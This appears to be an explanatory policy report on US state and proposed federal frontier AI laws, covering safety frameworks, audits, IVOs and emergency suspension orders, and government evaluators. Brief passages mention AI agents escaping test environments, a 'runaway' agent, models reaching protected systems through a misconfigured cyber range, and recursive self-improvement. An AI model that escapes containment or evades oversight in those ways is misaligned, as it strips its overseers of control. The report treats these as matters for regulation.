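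Under these laws, only the developer has to approve a model's release. Its framework must explain how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. If a company's framework promises not to sell any model until it passes a certain test, and the company sells one that failed, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million after the release.

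### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois will require outside checks. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to carry one out every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would qualify at the start of 2028, and the requirement would apply to it from the end of March.

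The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor needs appropriate experience and gets access to all necessary materials, but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

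Illinois SB 315 requires a compliance audit. Latham & Watkins describes it that way, and Wilson Sonsini describes an audit of compliance with the law's framework requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls it "independent verification", but also says companies will have to show that their processes work as intended, which is consistent with a compliance audit. The audit would not cover the quality of the tests a company promises, unless the statute or the framework itself set a standard for them.

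Even so, the audit could change how companies behave. An attorney general who receives a transparency report has only the developer's account of what it did. An auditor who can ask for the records behind that account is much more likely to notice if those records don't exist.

### California's auditors without an audit

California enacted two laws in September 2026 about people who check AI systems, but it still doesn't require any frontier developer to be checked. Governor Newsom signed one of them, SB 813, on September 9. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, announced a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party safety assessments.

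The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to work out how auditors can apply for designation as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks an AI system poses, employs people with enough technical skill, and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result of the assessment. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

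The scheme is voluntary under section 8898.4, so no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. A designated IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it might not have any frontier developers as clients.

Developers would have a stronger reason to volunteer for an audit if it protected them in court, but the signed law offers little protection. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if criminals used a developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sued, the developer could present its audit as evidence that it had been careful. The hospital could reply that the audit didn't cover hacking, and the court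 would weigh both. Even without this provision, a serious safety audit would often be relevant evidence in such a case.

Under an earlier version of SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify models, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff, such as the hospital in the example, would have had to overcome that presumption. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of that version also describes assessments against an "advanced safety standard", separate from audits of compliance with state law. Legislators removed the presumption, the commission and the advanced standard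 before Newsom signed the bill, so descriptions of SB 813 that include any of them are out of date.

From January 1, 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the same agency before offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer needs to comply with state law.

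SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the registration rule would probably cover an audit of whether a company does so, even if the company ordered the audit voluntarily. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can help design a virus would probably not need to register, because it examines the model and not the company's controls. The rule may also not cover an auditor who checks compliance only with Illinois law, since the registration form has auditors list the California laws they work under.

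Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, was materially responsible for its subject at the client company. Individuals may not negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterward, but the final law does not. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, and their reports must disclose any material gaps in the access or information they had. This disclosure requirement may be the most useful, because a clean report means little if the company withheld important records. Licensed accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their profession's standards.

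An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. Registration doesn't show that an auditor is good, and the agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

Virginia's SB 384, enacted this year, only directs a state commission to study an IVO system, though earlier versions of the bill would have set one up, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

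### What legislators took out

California nearly adopted the audit requirement that Illinois now has. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. This reason does not explain why legislators later removed the audits. The final law only requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties, so a developer that uses them very little could comply by saying so.

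Other late changes also favored developers. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the final amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept risk assessments of internal models out of public view. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, so the new bill's supporters had good reason to accept a version he would sign.

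New York gave up more of its original bill. The legislature's original RAISE Act required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and review them every year, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also prohibited deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*.

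That prohibition was the only rule in any of these laws under which compliance would have depended on the risk posed by the model itself. The developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have challenged that decision afterward, so the rule would not have created a licensing system. But a company that followed a weak framework perfectly could still have broken the law, which is generally not possible under the amended act.

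Industry lobbying was one reason for the retreat. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after technology companies lobbied against it. In December 2025, she agreed to sign the original text on the understanding that legislators would make her changes the following year. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The other reason was consistency with California, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives as the purpose of several revisions. Developers benefit from having one set of definitions to follow, but California's law had already lost its own audit requirement when New York matched it.

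New York kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and gained an office that can write rules. If the state later wants stricter reporting, that office may be able to require some of it without a new statute.

### The evidence so far

It is too early to judge these laws by their results. New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce until January 2027, and Illinois' first audits are more than a year away. California has required large developers to publish frameworks for most of a year. But the legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers were already doing so voluntarily, so the frameworks' existence is weak evidence that the law has worked. It would be stronger evidence if a company that had published nothing began to, or if the frameworks became more specific.

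Outsiders know even less about incidents. Developers' reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must produce summaries of anonymized, combined information. The first may show how many incidents the office reviewed, but probably not which developers had them. A low number would be hard to interpret because the definition of an incident leaves out so much. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due at the same time, and New York's first incident report is due a year later.

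Enforcement should be easier to follow. The attorney general can recover a penalty only through a civil action, and lawsuits are normally public.

### Can a company's own promise be a standard?

The main criticism of these statutes is that they let each developer choose the standard it will meet. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum for any of them. A company that promises three weeks of testing by outside biologists before each release breaks the law if it stops after two weeks. A company that promises only "appropriate" testing could stop after two days and argue that this was appropriate. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make weaker and vaguer promises.

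Companies can also change the commitments in their frameworks, and California gives them 30 days to publish a material change. Read literally, this would let a company drop a test on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that would have failed it, and publish the new framework four weeks later. The transparency report is a partial safeguard, because it has to summarize the steps the company took under its framework, and a materially misleading statement about compliance is a violation. The company would also have to justify the change publicly.

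SB 53 makes a developer's published promises enforceable. Before the law, a developer that ignored its own safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had deceived customers. Now ignoring the policy is itself a violation, whether or not anyone was harmed. The attorney general only has to prove that the company failed to do what it wrote, not that the model was dangerous or that some other test would have been better. This makes the case much easier for a state with few AI specialists. The rules can also keep up with the technology, since companies revise their frameworks far more often than legislators revise statutes.

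This reply is sound for specific promises, as long as someone discovers when a company breaks them. SB 53 gives officials no new power to inspect a developer's records, so discovery in California depends largely on employees, journalists and the company's own reports. Illinois' audit addresses that problem, but it does much less about vague promises, because an auditor can't easily show that a company has broken a commitment that requires almost nothing. Competition, public criticism and attention from customers may lead companies to strengthen their frameworks, but the statutes don't require them to.

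### When a federal rule will do instead

All three laws let developers meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal rule. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and as long as it does, the state treats it as complying with the state reporting rules.

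This is different from preemption, because the state decides which federal rules qualify and has to withdraw the designation if a rule stops qualifying. The state can also designate voluntary federal guidance, which makes it enforceable under state law against developers that opt in. If the Commerce Department published voluntary guidance asking for reports within ten days, California could designate it. A developer that had opted in and then reported on day 12 would be within California's ordinary 15-day limit but would still violate SB 53, which treats a failure to meet the chosen federal standard as a violation.

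New York has almost the same clause, but developers that use it must send the state a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is also shorter than California's, at 72 hours, so a federal rule is less likely to count as equivalent. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress this summer, proposed a 15-day limit. California could plausibly have accepted that as equivalent, but New York would have had difficulty doing so.

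In Illinois, the state agency must designate equivalent federal requirements, whereas California and New York only allow their offices to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois clause covers catastrophic risk mitigation and independent audits as well as incident reports. If Congress required audits at least as strict as Illinois', a developer could satisfy both governments with one audit.

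The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 probably doesn't qualify in any of the three states, because it sets no standard for reporting incidents and doesn't require developers to reduce risk or hire an auditor. A developer that gives the NSA the full 30 days must still file every report the states require.

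## What a federal statute would add: the FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The state laws let developers write their own standards, and none gives an official the power to hold back a model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would have a federal official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. It would also require the largest developers to hire outsiders to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members from both parties, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

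### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the state laws do, but its financial tests are different. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Both tests include affiliates' revenue and spending, and both are reapplied on the first day of every month. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

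Adding spending to the test partly solves the problem of well-funded laboratories that have sold very little. A company that spent $2 billion over three years and earned $20 million a year would be large under the bill, though its revenue is far below the states' $500 million threshold. A laboratory with no revenue would still escape, however much it spent. The bill would also treat some companies more lightly than the states do. A conglomerate with $10 billion in annual sales that trained a single frontier model for $400 million would be large in California but would fall into the lowest federal tier.

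Two details of the definitions could cause disputes. Spending counts if it goes toward developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, but the bill doesn't mention the cost of running a finished model for customers. A company close to a threshold would have reason to argue that its new data center was for customers. The definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly.

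### What the lower tiers would owe

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. A "substantial modification" would require another report. The bill's examples include releasing a model's weights and adding a feature, if the change is significant enough to need a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a model for a year would probably have to report again before publishing the model's weights.

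The bill also covers developers that give an unreleased model to selected companies so they can fix their software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. If the recipients are under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, the developer could send its report to the Commerce Department and publish it only when the model reaches a wider audience. The government would then know about the model before attackers could read the report.

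The FRONTIER Act's rules on critical safety incidents are stricter than those in California and New York, where the theft of a model's weights counts only once it has led to death or injury. The Act drops that condition for both theft and loss of control. Unauthorized access alone would count, so a developer would have to report an employee who opened the weights without permission, even if no copy left the building. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

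These rules would probably cover more of this year's escapes from test environments than the state laws do. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a developer that shut down a runaway agent within an hour could argue that it never lost control.

Large developers would also have to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. It would cover similar subjects to those in SB 53, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. This could prevent a company from promising only "appropriate" testing, because the Under Secretary could specify which tests are appropriate and how long they should last.

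The bill's wording makes this power less secure than its sponsors suggest. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as conforming to the federal minimum requirements. However, the bill's section on frameworks does not require them to conform, and the penalties there apply to violations of that section. A court might well read the requirement into the section, but a company with a weak framework would have an argument against a fine. Congress could remove that argument by adding one line that states the requirement.

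Every year, a large developer would have to hire a third party to audit its compliance with its own framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems, but could require it to read sensitive material on the company's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The framework and the first audit would both be due a year after enactment, so the first audits could take place before there is much compliance to check.

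Several of the bill's requirements cover internal use, because a laboratory may run its most capable model for months before selling it, or never sell it. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary agreed to. Incident reports would have to state whether an internal model was involved.

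Violating any of these duties could cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A large developer that published its framework 60 days late could owe up to $60 million. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. Large developers would also have to register every year or face a smaller penalty of $10,000 a day.

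### Judging the largest developers' safeguards

In addition to the yearly audit, very large developers would each have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess their safeguards continuously. This requirement would take effect a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client, so a shortage of qualified applicants could postpone it indefinitely.

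The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time so that the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft the government hadn't seen. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it will do about any weaknesses, and the IVO would have seven more to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer would have to send this opinion and other material to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. If new information invalidated a favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report.

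The bill does not clearly require a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. It penalizes a developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, misses a report or misleads the government, but not one that replies on time that it disagrees with a critical assessment and changes nothing. The Under Secretary's rules must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap, but the bill sets no penalty for developers that break those rules. In most cases the pressure to change would come from publication, since the developer has to post a redacted version of the assessment.

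### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would judge whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, the test asks whether

B > p × L,

where B is the value of the benefits, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose a model promises $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes.

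Suppose a safeguard costing $200 million would halve the probability of the disaster. It would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, or 25 times its cost. A sensible regulator would want the company to adopt it, but the model already passes the bill's test without it. American negligence law often uses a better test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). It considers whether the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The bill instead compares the model's total benefit with its total expected harm, so the more useful a model is, the more danger its developer may leave in place.

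The definition also does not specify which benefits to count. If the company's previous model already provides $45 billion of the $50 billion, the new one adds only $5 billion, which is less than the expected loss. The new model passes if the IVO counts all its benefits and fails if it counts only the additional ones.

The probability is even harder to settle. Two competent verifiers could easily differ by a factor of ten about an event that has never happened. If the probability in the example were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail. The bill also gives no method for comparing deaths with revenue. It does not address the fact that customers and shareholders would receive much of the benefit, while a pandemic would also kill people who had never used the model.

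The test can still be defended, because a rule against any significant chance of catastrophe could keep a model off the market even if the model would save many more lives than it endangered. New York's original ban on "unreasonable" risk left officials and courts to decide what was reasonable, whereas the federal definition at least specifies the quantities that matter. Congress could keep that definition and add a duty to adopt any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes.

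### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, and could raise them but not lower them. The Under Secretary is supposed to set them to cover every developer whose work presents catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

Those advances are mostly a reason to lower the threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 1.5 × 10^26 in 2027 and 7.5 × 10^25 in 2028. The 2028 model would be as dangerous as the first, but it would fall below the threshold and its developer would have no obligations. Even if the Under Secretary recognized the problem,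 they would have no power to correct it.

Cheaper hardware has a similar effect on the money tests. If training costs fall, a company could build a frontier model without spending $1 billion over three years, and then it would not need a framework or an audit.

Raising the thresholds makes more sense in other cases, because inflation gradually pushes companies over a fixed dollar amount and 10^26 operations may one day be routine for models that nobody worries about. Small developers also benefit from knowing that an official can't suddenly bring them under the law. But a rule that let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold after public notice would give them time to prepare and would fit the bill's stated aim much better. The voluntary federal review avoids this problem because it has no compute threshold.

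### How an emergency order would work

The government's strongest new power would be an emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. If an IVO concludes that a very large developer's model poses such a risk because its safeguards are inadequate, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against developers too small to need an IVO.

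The process begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the request arrives on March 11, the decision is due by April 10 and the order expires on April 15. A developer that requests a hearing on March 2 could get a decision by April 1, and the order would then expire on April 8 unless a final order replaced it. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

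At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the developer all the information behind it. These requirements offer the developer limited protection, because the Secretary makes the decision and can choose the hearing officer.

A final order requires a written finding, with facts and reasons, and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding on current facts for each renewal. If the danger ends earlier, the Secretary must lift the order. A developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

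Developers could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn an order that was unlawful or "arbitrary" and "capricious". The latter is a deferential standard under which an order stands if the official had sound reasons for it, even if the judges would have chosen differently.

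Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed it. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, most claims against it would never reach a judge. This is a serious omission, because the June directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline lasted less than three weeks, and the government could have done the same thing under the bill with almost no judicial review. The bill does require the Secretary to notify Congress of every order within three days, but only final orders must be published.

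Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully disobeyed one could face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

These powers would solve most of the problem if NSA testers discovered on day 25 of a voluntary review that a model could seize control of electricity substations. The Secretary could issue a provisional order that day, covering Americans as well as foreigners, without having to argue that answering a question amounts to an export. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Although it could cover a modified copy of the model, it wouldn't stop a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone from using them.

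The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any order that bypassed it. This would prevent a repeat of the June directive if the government cited such a risk as its reason. If the government gave another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign military intelligence, a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

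### One developer under four sets of rules

A hypothetical developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months, it had $6 billion in revenue and spent $8 billion on AI development. Its revenue last year was $2 billion.

| | Status | Main duties | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Covered only if the NSA director finds that the model passes a secret cyber threshold | None; it may offer up to 30 days of access | None |
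| California (SB 53) | Large | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | None |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Large | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Large but not very large | Framework under federal minimum requirements, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | Yearly compliance audit |

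The developer's compute and revenue make no difference under the executive order. In California and Illinois, the $2 billion it earned last year is four times the threshold for a large developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, its $6 billion in revenue over 36 months meets the top tier's revenue threshold, but its $8 billion in spending is $2 billion below the spending threshold. It therefore needs an auditor to check that it follows its framework, but does not need an IVO to judge whether the framework is adequate.

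The result could change quickly. Suppose the company now spends $500 million a month on development, while the months dropping out of the 36-month window cost $100 million each. The total rises by $400 million a month and reaches $10 billion in five months. The company would then have 90 days to hire an IVO, if the IVO system were already running.

A rival with the same revenue and an equally capable model could stay out of the top tier by training more cheaply, even though its model might need verification just as much. The spending test is probably better at identifying companies that can afford an IVO than companies that need one.

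### The June draft

The FRONTIER Act began as one part of a much larger proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on June 4. The draft's four titles covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft also incorporated earlier bipartisan bills, including one that would give CAISI a permanent statutory basis.

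The draft used the states' $500 million revenue test and applied the heavier duties to one main tier of companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that every company in that tier would have needed an audit by a licensed IVO twice a year. That would have included the developer in the example above. In July the sponsors limited the IVO requirement to very large developers and required an ordinary compliance audit for the next tier. The change spares middle-sized companies a considerable expense, but nobody outside those companies would have a duty to say whether their safeguards work.

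The July bill allows 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the draft. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date", according to Capitol Releases, but asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions. AVERI works on auditing AI companies, so its support for a bill that requires audits is not surprising.

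Much of the opposition to the draft concerned its three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought the preemption made it harmful overall. Hendrix reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

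### Testing or permission before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying them. The department could demand code, training data and model weights. Developers that deployed a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

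This is compulsory government inspection with some of the force of licensing. A developer must participate before it can release a model, but the bill sets no score that the model must reach. A developer whose model did badly could argue that it had met its obligation and was free to sell the model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, gives the government a way to stop a dangerous model but no right to test one before release. A law that combined the two would let inspectors find a danger in time for the Secretary to act on it.

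Some Democrats want full licensing. Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed that companies obtain a federal charter and that high-risk systems receive federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and doesn't define an "AI company". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

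### Trahan's revisions and the next Congress

On November 19, Trahan set out a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that her revision would also broaden developers' duties to report incidents. Developers would face new disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

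The additions on recursive self-improvement would address a gap in the July bill. The bill covers internal use, but mainly the risk that a model causes mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that speeds up a laboratory's research could make the next model much harder to control without causing either. Disclosure would help officials see how far self-improvement had progressed, but they would still need a way to judge what level was unacceptable.

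The present Congress has little time to pass the FRONTIER Act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November, and that the bill could join others from the original package for a House vote in December. Eleven of those others had passed the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

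The new Democratic majorities make a hearing and a House vote more likely, but may make the bill harder to enact. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November and expected divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If the bill left stricter state laws in place, it would lose its main appeal to companies and Republicans who want one national standard, and it would still need some of those Republicans' votes in the Senate.

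The White House's record on weaker proposals is discouraging. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, though that was before Mythos and the June order. Trump might also object to the emergency process, which would prevent him from acting against a dangerous model in other ways. But Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's outlet that both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Those parts of the bill are the most likely to become law, perhaps with a compromise on preemption. The stronger powers, such as emergency orders and verification by IVOs, may have to wait for a different president or a worse incident.

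## Government inspection: what public evaluators can and cannot establish

Emergency orders and safety frameworks work only if someone outside the company can tell how dangerous a model is. Two government bodies have seriously tried to do this. One is the US Commerce Department's CAISI, which this fall became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The other is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization in the government's technology department. AISI publishes more of its work, so much of the public evidence comes from British tests of American models.

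### The case for public inspectors

The argument for public inspectors is that they can hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, the law can give them power to compel access, they don't depend on fees from the company they examine, and they answer to elected officials.

Classified knowledge matters most for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that information secret. The government's advantage is smaller in cybersecurity. AISI built its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design, but a private evaluator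 could have hired SpecterOps too.

Secret tests are also harder to check. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Outsiders know about the mistake because AISI published it. The NSA's classified benchmark could contain a similar mistake, and a developer whose model was wrongly designated as a result might never find out. An agency can reduce the problem by publishing its methods and withholding only the questions, which reviewers with security clearances could check.

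Neither AISI nor CAISI can yet require developers to provide access to their models. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary and, according to NIST, cover assessment both before and after release. Congress could compel unwilling developers to give the government access, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would. But it could also give private evaluators a right of access, as the FRONTIER Act would. Compulsory tests may also be worse than voluntary ones, because an unwilling developer could hand over its model without advising evaluators on how to get the best performance from it.

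Public funding means that CAISI doesn't lose a client when it reports bad news. It could still become too close to the companies, a problem known as regulatory capture. Few people can test frontier models, laboratories pay them far more than governments do, and an inspector may hope to work for a laboratory later. CAISI also has a promotional role, since NIST says its mandate includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar double role until 1996, when Congress removed its duty to promote aviation after the ValuJet crash in Florida.

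Companies may value a relationship with CAISI for reasons unrelated to safety. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI were a form of political insurance for businesses that buy their models. If he is right, an agreement helps a developer regardless of what the tests find.

Companies sometimes pay for public inspections too. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and New York's new AI office will charge large developers for its costs. These fees are less corrupting than those paid to an auditor, because a developer can't switch to a more lenient agency.

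The more practical objection is a shortage of staff. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Running tests is cheap. The median run on Zero Energy, AISI's cybersecurity range, cost $168 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But AISI had spent five months building the range, and the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A public evaluator mainly needs people who can keep designing harder tests.

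David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The delay can be short if the tests already exist. The median run for the slower GPT-6 Astra took under two days, and testers can run many copies at once. Building new tests and arguing about the results would take longer.

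This year's events count most heavily against the claim about elected officials. In April, within days of the arrival of CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, the White House asked him to resign. According to Hindustan Times, some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. White House officials had already made it take down its announcement of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements.

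By November, CAISI still had no permanent director, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to AP. Supporters told AP that the arrangement could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. But voters can't hold anyone responsible for findings they never see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to relying on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify.

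Britain's AISI also belongs to a government department and publishes detailed results, so political control doesn't necessarily prevent an evaluator from publishing. Publishing may be easier for AISI, though, because most of the leading models it tests come from American companies.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April. After the June instruction, it still published assessments of two more Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release, but that it lagged behind the best American models. The joint assessment reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3's hacking ability.

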